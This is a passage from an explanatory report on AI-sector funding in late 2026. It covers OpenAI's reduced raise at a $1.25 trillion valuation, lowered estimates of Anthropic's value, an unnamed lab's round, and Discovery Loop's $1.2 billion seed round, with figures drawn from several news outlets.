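Shares in AI companies fell sharply while the lab was negotiating, and OpenAI had to accept less money at a lower valuation than it had wanted. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that OpenAI had planned to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investor demand. On 6 November it received the first $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

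The Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, also citing Bloomberg, links the reduction directly to the fall in public AI shares. In *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), it writes that investors feared companies were spending too much on data centres, and that the US midterm elections might create new obstacles to building them. Potential buyers of Anthropic shares had also lowered their estimates of its value, from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. The News International's *OpenAI gets massive funding*, which draws on Reuters, gives higher figures: a fall from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, and an original target of $1.5 trillion for OpenAI.

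No report appears to link the fall in shares to the lab's own round. The fall could still affect the round considerably, because investors price a private company partly by what similar companies are worth. OpenAI's valuation was 11 per cent below its target by Bloomberg's figures and 17 per cent below by Reuters'. The same reductions would take the lab's valuation from $40 billion to about $36 billion or $33 billion. Worries about data centres also affect the lab directly, since it needs somewhere to install a gigawatt of Nvidia's machines from early 2027.

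The reported terms have barely changed. In September, The Information reported a raise of $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more, and in November, Business Insider reported $5 billion at $40 billion. The later figures are at the bottom of the earlier range, which might reflect caution among investors or more precise reporting. Business Insider's account came out just as OpenAI was closing the first part of its round, when investors already knew that the market had turned.

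Investors were still funding AI companies. OpenAI's reduced valuation was about 47 per cent higher than in March. On 2 December CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reported that Discovery Loop, which Dean co-founded, had closed its seed round with a founding team of 43 people. The $1.2 billion was a quarter of the sum Thinking Machines Lab was seeking, and seed investors expect to take more risk on less evidence. But the round shows that a new laboratory with well-known founders could still raise more than $1 billion after the fall in AI shares.
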